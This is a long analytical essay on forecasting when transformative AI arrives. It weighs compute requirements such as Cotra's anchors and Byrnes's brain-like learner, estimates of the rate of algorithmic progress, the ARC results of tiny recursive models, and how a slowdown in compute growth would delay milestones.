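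Existing algorithms can also learn from little experience if they use more computation to rehearse it. EfficientZero V2, for example, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan moves and reuse old experience. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, its average score was 2.4 times the human baseline, although it did badly on some games that need long exploration.

A few methods reduce both the data and the compute needed for training. In one experiment, a transformer trained first on patterns from simple grid simulations then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster. But according to the reply, most methods that need less data will probably need more compute, and the compute needed to train a human-level AI is unlikely to be within three orders of magnitude of the best consumer GPU. A requirement a thousand times Byrnes's estimate would roughly equal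 the compute used to train GPT-4.

Byrnes answered in the comments that people born deaf and blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, so abundant sensory data cannot explain why humans learn quickly. He also counts rehearsal as experience. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained on 40 million games, he thinks the 40 million figure still matters even if the program played all but a hundred of them inside its own model of the game.

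His best argument is that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 simulated years exploring, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The reply gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Neither claim was backed by a trial.

Byrnes bases his compute figure mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, so the dispute over data matters less for it than it seems to. If Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more accurate, the same 20 years of learning take $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, 30 times Byrnes's requirement but still far below those of the Direct Approach and Cotra's neural network anchors.

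### World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton also think language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, but their arguments don't imply that a better kind of system would take little compute to train.

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the machine's own actions would change it. The machine can then test a plan before acting. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may well use deep learning, though not a language model. His proposal changes the learning signal but does not have to change the architecture. The world model in Dreamer 4, a system that finds diamonds in Minecraft, is a large transformer. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised only inside that model.

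Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to language models learning mainly from what people have written. He wants an agent to keep acting, observing the results and adjusting throughout its life, so that real outcomes correct its mistakes. Developers usually stop training a language model before they release it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly provides what he wants, since a program failing its tests is a real outcome, but continual learning after release would be a larger change.

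A forecaster can't derive a compute estimate from either proposal. Learning from video or from years of trial and error could easily take more computation than learning from text, and Sutton has long argued that general methods that exploit growing computation are the most effective in the end. Byrnes's algorithm would also use a world model and learn continually, but he makes a specific claim about how little compute it would need.

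### Past the lifetime anchor

The natural benchmark for such a learner is the computation a human brain performs in one lifetime. At Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain performs $10^{24}$ FLOP in $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of that. PaLM took two and a half lifetimes' worth of computation in 2022, and GPT-4 took 20. The largest published estimate for any model, about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 4, equals 500 lifetimes. This comparison depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed.

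| Benchmark | Compute | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime at $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | $10^{22}$ FLOP | 50,000 |
| Lifetime at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper limit | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 5,000 |
| Lifetime at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 500 |
| Lifetime at $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range | $10^{26}$ FLOP | 5 |
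| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after her adjustments | $10^{28}$ FLOP | 0.05 |

Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, transformers have had more computation than a person gets, but they still don't match people at everything. Patel's example is operating an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control, which people learn within hours and AI systems still can't do well after millions of hours of demonstrations. So transformers, as currently trained, learn at least some abilities less efficiently than people do. For other abilities the comparison is harder, because nobody could read a language model's training text in one lifetime, let alone learn as many languages and subjects from it.

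A learner as efficient as the brain may still need only $10^{24}$ FLOP. The brain's learning process reaches human ability with whatever computation the brain does, and a different process's failure to reach it is not evidence about how much that is. Transformers may also still reach human ability with more compute. Cotra's lifetime anchor, which allows for cruder algorithms than the brain's, is 20 times Grok 4's total training compute.

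The compute a brain uses over a lifetime is also no longer expensive. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips for under $10 an hour. At the chips' rated speed, $10^{24}$ FLOP would have cost about a million dollars, and Byrnes's own figure of $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP about $22,000. Thousands of organisations could have paid for such a run if they had known what to train. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that compute became cheap enough only recently, so researchers have not had long to use it to search for such a learner.

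### Small recursive networks on ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles give a limited test of whether design can replace scale. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2025 a system called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, scored 40.3% on the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1.

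*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported better results with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters in two layers. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, beating several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

TRM gets its power from applying the same small network $f$ many times to one puzzle. It keeps two sets of numbers, $z_L$ for detailed work and $z_H$ for the overall solution. With $x$ for the encoded puzzle, one cycle is

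$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\; z_H + x) \quad \text{(several times)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\; z_L)$$

and the model runs several such cycles before it answers. HRM used separate networks for the two updates, an idea inspired by the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that one shared network works better, which suggests that HRM's success did not depend on its brain-like division of labour.

These models are weak evidence for a new paradigm. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the function $f$ in TRM is itself a stack of transformer blocks, so TRM is new mainly in applying them repeatedly. The models are also trained specifically for puzzles and cannot write a letter or fix a program. Leading large language models have since overtaken them and now score far above 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

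The small design scored around 45% at a tiny fraction of the scale that larger models needed for a similar score. Nobody has shown that it could match today's leading models with any amount of compute, so its compute-equivalent gain at their level of performance is unknown. Byrnes's argument requires a design that keeps its advantage across every kind of task, but the recursive models have shown an advantage only on a few kinds of puzzle.

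### Replies from people who expect gradual progress

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a brain-like algorithm may exist but thinks researchers would probably find an inefficient version first. That version might need a thousand times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts. Using Carlsmith's figure for lifetime compute, that is $10^{27}$ FLOP, twice the total used to train Grok 4. Researchers could also combine the algorithm with language models and train it on human text, so its abilities would build on the existing trend. The commenter expects a system trained on a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

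Byrnes expects no such gradual stage. He thinks the new algorithm would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, because a learner that can't copy human knowledge has already solved the hard problems by the time it is useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. The commenter answers that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Even within AlphaZero's approach, going from a skilled player's level to far above the best player's probably takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

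The commenter has the stronger argument about how much compute a first version would use. Developers have usually made a method work before they made it efficient, and they now own clusters that can supply $10^{27}$ FLOP. Byrnes is right that an algorithm this good would not always need that much, but a forecaster wants to know how much compute the first transformative system will use, and that could be thousands of times the minimum possible.

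People can accept that language models learn inefficiently and still expect them to suffice. Patel argues that training can be absurdly wasteful and still be profitable, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. That makes it reasonable to teach a model to program by having it read every public repository, which would make no sense for a person. This works best for common tasks that a developer can prepare the model for. For jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, the laboratories hope to automate AI research first and let the models find a better way to learn. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful research tools but doubts that they will find the new algorithm largely on their own.

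### Would existing chips suit it?

Today's chips are very good at the large matrix multiplications that transformers need. A brain-like algorithm might do fewer operations and still run slowly on these chips, because moving data between memory and processor takes time that a FLOP count leaves out.

Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of learned information. A gaming graphics card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after readers reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That no longer fits in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the card, although he stands by his conclusion. He also came to think a learner needs much more capacity than it ends up using, because it must track many possible explanations until the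 evidence favours one. If so, training would need more memory than running the finished system.

Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and computing, argued that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, not speed. A rough calculation supports him if the machine has to store every synapse. At one byte each, $10^{14}$ synapses take up 100,000 gigabytes, about the memory of 700 Nvidia H200 chips.

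Such a learner could also run slowly on GPUs. By Cannell's figures, a GPU can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Transformer training avoids this delay by using each fetched parameter on many tokens at once. But a commenter on Byrnes's hardware estimate objects that the brain's signals are very sparse, with only a few connections active at any moment. In the worst case, such an algorithm would have to fetch a new byte for every operation, and the chip would run at a thousandth of its rated speed. A lifetime of $10^{24}$ operations would then take as much GPU time as $10^{27}$ FLOP at the rated speed.

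A learner that processes many experiences at once can fetch less data for each one, and Byrnes expects researchers to find ways to do this early on. This would be harder if the algorithm has to learn skills in order, each building on the one before, as children seem to. Still, GPUs began as graphics chips and now run many kinds of program, so researchers could probably adapt a new algorithm to them. Unsuitable hardware might make the first version up to a thousand times more expensive, but the largest developers could still afford it.

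### What becomes of the two estimates

With its corrected constants, the Direct Approach gives a requirement of $2.8\times10^{32}$ FLOP. If a learner as efficient as the brain exists and somebody finds it first, that figure is too high by about eight orders of magnitude, or by five if the first version takes $10^{27}$ FLOP. Nobody could correct the figure in advance with a measured gain, because nobody has the algorithm. The Direct Approach would then not be a best guess, though it could still be an upper bound under the conditions described earlier.

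Cotra's neural network anchors would also fail as best guesses, because they estimate how much training data a model needs from existing networks. Her lifetime anchor, which she gave only 5% of the weight, would become the relevant one. The extra compute she allowed for algorithms cruder than the brain's would shrink as researchers improved the new algorithm.

But the lifetime anchor can't be used to predict when this would happen. Cotra turns a compute requirement into a date by estimating when somebody could afford it, and developers have been able to afford $10^{24}$ FLOP since at least 2022. The date would depend on when somebody finds the algorithm. Byrnes thinks that is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but he doesn't derive this estimate from any amount of compute.

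## Can a trend in algorithmic progress stand in for future paradigms?

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster must estimate how fast compute budgets will grow and how fast algorithms will improve. Cotra and Epoch AI both treat algorithmic progress as a trend that will continue. Researchers measured that trend over years in which paradigms changed, so extending it can account for future paradigms without anyone having to predict them, but only if later changes happen about as often as the earlier ones and help about as much.

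### Turning FLOP into years

Suppose a requirement $R$ assumes the algorithms of a certain year, and the largest training run of that year used $C_0$. If compute budgets grow by a factor $g$ each year and algorithms become more efficient by a factor $a$, somebody can afford the training after

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log(g\,a)}\ \text{years}$$

Cotra assumed that requirements would halve every two to three years, so $a$ is about 1.3. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like this one, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She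 wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra considered breakthroughs separately, as the chance that training a transformative model would go from practically impossible to broadly feasible. The transformer falls between this category and steady progress. It did not make something impossible feasible, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2023 compute budgets. Steady progress of 30% a year would take 22 years to produce the same gain.

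### How the forecast moved to 2030

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that this rate was the main reason Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. He took his figures from John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's that added the effect of AI on AI research. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold in Epoch's data. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold instead of about 2.8-fold, and algorithms improved threefold instead of 1.3-fold.

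Putting these rates into the formula shows how much each correction matters. The table starts from GPT-3's $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020 and uses Cotra's central requirement of $3\times10^{34}$ FLOP.

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6 times | 2040 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 times | 2036 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 2032 |
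| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 2031 |

The algorithmic rate accounts for most of the difference in dates, as Alexander says. If Cotra had kept her initial 16-month halving time, the first row would read 2036, so her adjustment accounts for about half of the error from this input. The published models give other dates because they do not hold growth constant. Davidson's original settings, for example, let physical compute grow by only about 25% a year after 2029.

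Crox's review, *Takeoff speeds update*, attributes the new date to both growth rates and a lower compute requirement. Epoch's growth rates by themselves move Davidson's forecast of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms moves it to 2032 by itself. The two changes together give late 2028 in Crox's central scenario, and his average over several scenarios is 2030.

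To get the lower requirement, Crox assumed that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute a model would need to go from automating a small share of tasks to automating all of them. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. So about half of the move to 2030 depends on a judgement of how capable o1 and its contemporaries were, and Alexander's essay leaves this out.

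Starting again from current models has an advantage when paradigms change. The abilities Crox tried to judge already included whatever reinforcement learning had added by 2024, so he did not have to convert that gain into a rate of algorithmic progress. Only changes after 2024 can make the new compute requirement wrong.

Alexander also writes that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened since 2020, and that the arrival of reasoning models was too small a change to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. One published reply objects that reasoning models are such a shift, because they let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with far less extra training compute than earlier generations had needed. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning gave a one-off boost and soon becomes expensive. Reasoning models fall between such a shift and a one-off boost. Ho and Berg's central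 estimate is a gain of about tenfold, or one of Cotra's eleven orders of magnitude, which supports Alexander. But the time horizon has grown much faster since these models appeared, and a one-off tenfold gain would not explain a lasting acceleration.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made a more basic criticism. Cotra gave algorithmic progress a single value instead of a range, which he thought made her too confident. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. A range for $a$ would have given early dates more weight without anyone having to foresee their cause.

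### What the measured rate contains

The threefold rate comes mainly from Ho and colleagues, whose fit to language models from 2012 to 2023 gives 2.83-fold a year. That period includes the change from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from separate innovations and reached 3,360-fold over the same years, or 2.1-fold a year. Without the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, the innovations they counted come to a factor of 2.6, or only 9% a year.

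Extending the threefold rate therefore means expecting another change as large as the transformer about once a decade. The record contains only one such change, which is too few to establish how often they occur.

The 9% leaves out better data, however. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on the combinations using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. All the recipes were transformers, so the experiment measures progress within one architecture. They judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss on different texts is not comparable. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the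 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

This is about half the yearly rate that forecasters use. Paradigm changes could account for the difference, but the experiments were also too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they think filtering data may help large models less, since large models have room for text of mixed quality. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress remains after subtracting the contribution of compute. If much of this progress comes from selecting better text from the same stock, it could slow even while architectures keep improving.

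In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collects published estimates of algorithmic progress and finds that their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One method tracks the least compute used to reach a chosen level of ability, often with only a handful of models. The other fits a formula relating compute, ability and time. Ho used the second method in his own work, and concedes that it wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

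His own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, covering ten orders of magnitude takes 12 years at the bottom of that range, 6.5 at his best guess and 4.5 at the top. He doubts that architecture explains a rate that fast, because tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two networks are not that different.

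### The same models at 63% and at 0%

Even perfect data would not give a single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. The efficiency gain of Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against dense transformers. This is because the series has a different scaling exponent from LSTMs but the same one as dense transformers.

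Suppose the compute budget for these transformers grows 4.1-fold a year. Their scaling exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067, so an LSTM needs a much larger increase in compute to match each year's improvement in loss:

$$4.1^{\,0.093/0.067} \approx 7.1$$

Each year, the LSTM's requirement grows 7.1-fold while the transformer's budget grows 4.1-fold. The gain is the ratio of the two, so it rises by a factor of $7.1/4.1$, or 73% a year. With the 2017-style transformer's exponent of 0.089, the same calculation gives 59%. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 63% lies between these values.

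In this example, a dense transformer has the same exponent as the mixture-of-experts models, so its compute requirement also grows 4.1-fold a year. It always needs twice as much compute as they do, so the gain from using mixture-of-experts has a growth rate of zero.

The 63% comes from spending more on a design that already exists, so it requires no new inventions during these years and would stop if compute budgets stopped growing. Someone who plotted these models against a 2012 baseline would see steady algorithmic progress and might credit it to a series of new ideas.

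In practice, the gain from mixture-of-experts models may not be constant. Forethought cites two studies that put it at 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both it grows with compute. The zero in the example therefore comes from assuming a constant gain, and actual progress relative to dense transformers may be faster.

The choice of baseline for measuring algorithmic progress matters because compute requirements also assume a baseline. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 methods and the Direct Approach assumes Chinchilla-style transformers, so both need a rate of progress relative to transformers. If a forecaster uses 63% a year when the right figure is zero, the estimate will be off by a factor of about 130 after ten years. Compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would take another three and a half years to close that gap.

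Large gains over transformers that grow with scale would have to come from designs that scale better. The rate of algorithmic progress a forecaster needs therefore depends on whether researchers find such designs, which is the question forecasters were supposed to answer using the historical trend.

Part of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute. Using an earlier set of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but only every 13 months with compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of the progress at fixed compute still comes from the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

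### Do new paradigms arrive when they are needed?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander gives a different reason to trust trends. He argues that even if language models never become general AI, this need not delay general AI by much, because new paradigms come often, developers can scale them up quickly, and they tend to begin where the old one stopped working. If he is right, extending current progress gives roughly the right date even if the current method fails.

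For the first step he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted some number of years will probably last about as long again. If nothing as important as the transformer has appeared for $T$ years, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

$$\frac{T}{T+s}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

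The rule has a poor basis here. In 2018 it would have given even odds of another advance as large as the transformer by 2019, and in 2021, by 2025. Alexander still counts from 2017, which implies that he thinks none had arrived by either date. Both misses concern the same wait, so they are not independent, but they show how much the estimate depends on the year in which the rule is applied. The estimate also depends on which advances count as equally important. Alexander's list of landmarks includes written reasoning in 2024, two years before the essay, but nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and the deep learning of 2010.

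Lindy's law also implies that the yearly chance of a discovery falls as the wait goes on. Alexander expects it to rise, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI systems will soon help them. He therefore calls the rule an upper bound on the wait. That may hold for the rule's median estimate, but the full formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

His estimate for the next few years is more plausible than the rule he used to get it. If such advances came at random, on average once every nine years, there would be a 28% chance of one within three years and only a 5% chance of waiting more than 27 years. His rule and random arrival give about the same chance of an early advance, but neither gives the chance that the advance will supply whatever language models lack.

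Alexander's second claim is that a new paradigm will mature quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up and already own the computers a new paradigm would need. He is only partly right, because developers also had to learn how to train transformers. For example, the 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data went uncorrected for two years. A new design could need similar work even if the hardware is already in place, and more if it runs poorly on existing chips.

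The last step in Alexander's argument matters most for a compute forecast. He writes that developers will not risk a new paradigm as long as language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he predicts that they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and that progress will then resume from the same point at the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer already needed about 77 times less compute than an LSTM at 2017 budgets, and they found no sign that LSTMs had stopped improving. The transformer therefore did not take over from a stalled paradigm and continue at the same pace. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the time horizon began to grow faster, as Alexander himself had pointed out in his February essay. Past paradigms therefore give little reason to expect the next one to preserve the old rate of progress, and they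 may give some reason to expect a faster one.

Some researchers are also looking for alternatives before scaling fails. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. If Byrnes is right about a brain-like learner, such a learner could go from obscurity to superhuman ability quickly, which no trend in language models would predict.

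The idea that the search after a stall would be short has better support. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold at current budgets, so researchers could hardly miss it. A laboratory with a lot of compute may not need much insight to recognise a design that scales better, but it still has to propose the design and test it at a large enough scale for the advantage to show.

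### Yudkowsky's two routes

Yudkowsky treated the prospect of new paradigms as a reason to expect transformative AI earlier, not as a reason to expect trends to continue. In Alexander's summary of the argument, either deep learning succeeds early, or it would take until the 2050s and researchers find something better before then. In both cases, transformative AI would arrive before Cotra's date.

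The argument is strong as a correction to a forecast that considers only one route. Suppose that deep learning has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2052 and that some other method has an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

$$1 - 0.5\times0.7 = 0.65$$

A second route can only raise the total, but a forecaster who uses the threefold rate has already counted some of it, because that rate includes the transformer's gains. Adding a full separate allowance for new paradigms would count the same kind of discovery twice. Cotra's 1.3-fold rate left more room for a separate allowance, so Yudkowsky's criticism fits her model better than later ones.

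The two routes leave out the possibility that deep learning stalls and researchers fail to find a replacement before the 2050s. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this being unlikely, and his reason is that many people would be searching hard. That is plausible, but we cannot infer from it how long they would take.

Alexander judges that events followed the first route and that Yudkowsky's reasoning was basically right. That judgment is made early, because transformative AI has not arrived by either route, and it is generous, because Yudkowsky had predicted that the GPT design would stall early. Since he argued from two routes, his conclusion about dates did not depend on that prediction, but he gave no way to calculate a date from either route.

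### If compute growth slows

Gundlach and colleagues' result raises the possibility that algorithmic progress will slow along with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast in which it does. They start with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is METR's time horizon, $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the compute a developer uses for experiments. The second equation describes how research produces better algorithms. More experiments speed up this progress, and the exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

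If $E$ grows at a steady rate, $A$ eventually grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. The time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

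This depends on experiments being the only limit on research. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

They tested the first equation on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method is nearly the same and only the compute differs. Over about four orders of magnitude, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text. They estimate that ten times more compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times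 longer.

We can learn little about new paradigms from this test. Both families are transformers from about the same time, so a shared slope is no evidence that a different architecture would have the same slope. The test also doesn't bear on the second equation, which links discovery to compute. Most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks, and the line levels off somewhat at the top.

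For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Projected delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling-off may suggest, the delay to the one-week milestone grows from two years to seven.

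METR's later results make these dates look too late. By METR's measure, the best models could already do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling almost twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated. Faster progress would still fit their model if research compute had also grown faster. METR's investigation of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the model, because METR credited most of the faster progress there to AI's help with research, and in the model extra labour of any kind makes no difference.

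The delays are still a useful warning about what a steady rate of algorithmic progress leaves out. In the formula for $t$, a forecaster can lower $g$ and keep $a$ unchanged, but if $a$ depends on experiments that need compute, both fall together. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, ten orders of magnitude take about ten and a half years. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of physical compute alone extends this to 14 years, and halving both rates extends it to 21.

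In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI expects such a slowdown because larger expansions of compute take longer to complete. A developer can rent a small number of chips immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Epoch says political will or automated construction could shorten these delays.

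Developers could keep their largest training runs growing on trend for another year or two by moving compute away from other uses. That would protect $C$ but reduce $E$, and laboratories would run fewer of the experiments that might reveal a replacement for the transformer.

How much this hinders discovery depends on the kind of paradigm. Suppose a new design follows the transformer's steeper law from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so its advantage grows as compute to the power 0.28. Suppose also that it only matches the current design at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and that researchers need to see a threefold advantage before they trust it over a well-tuned rival. It would reach that advantage at about $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 50 times more compute. Researchers could run that comparison after about three years if the budget for a single experiment grows fourfold a year, or after nearly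 six if it only doubles each year.

A slowdown would also give laboratories more reason to look for alternatives, since buying more chips would no longer bring the same improvement. This extra searching could make up for the lost experiments if the new method already works at small scale, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like learner. It would help much less with a design whose advantage appears only in runs too expensive to use as tests.
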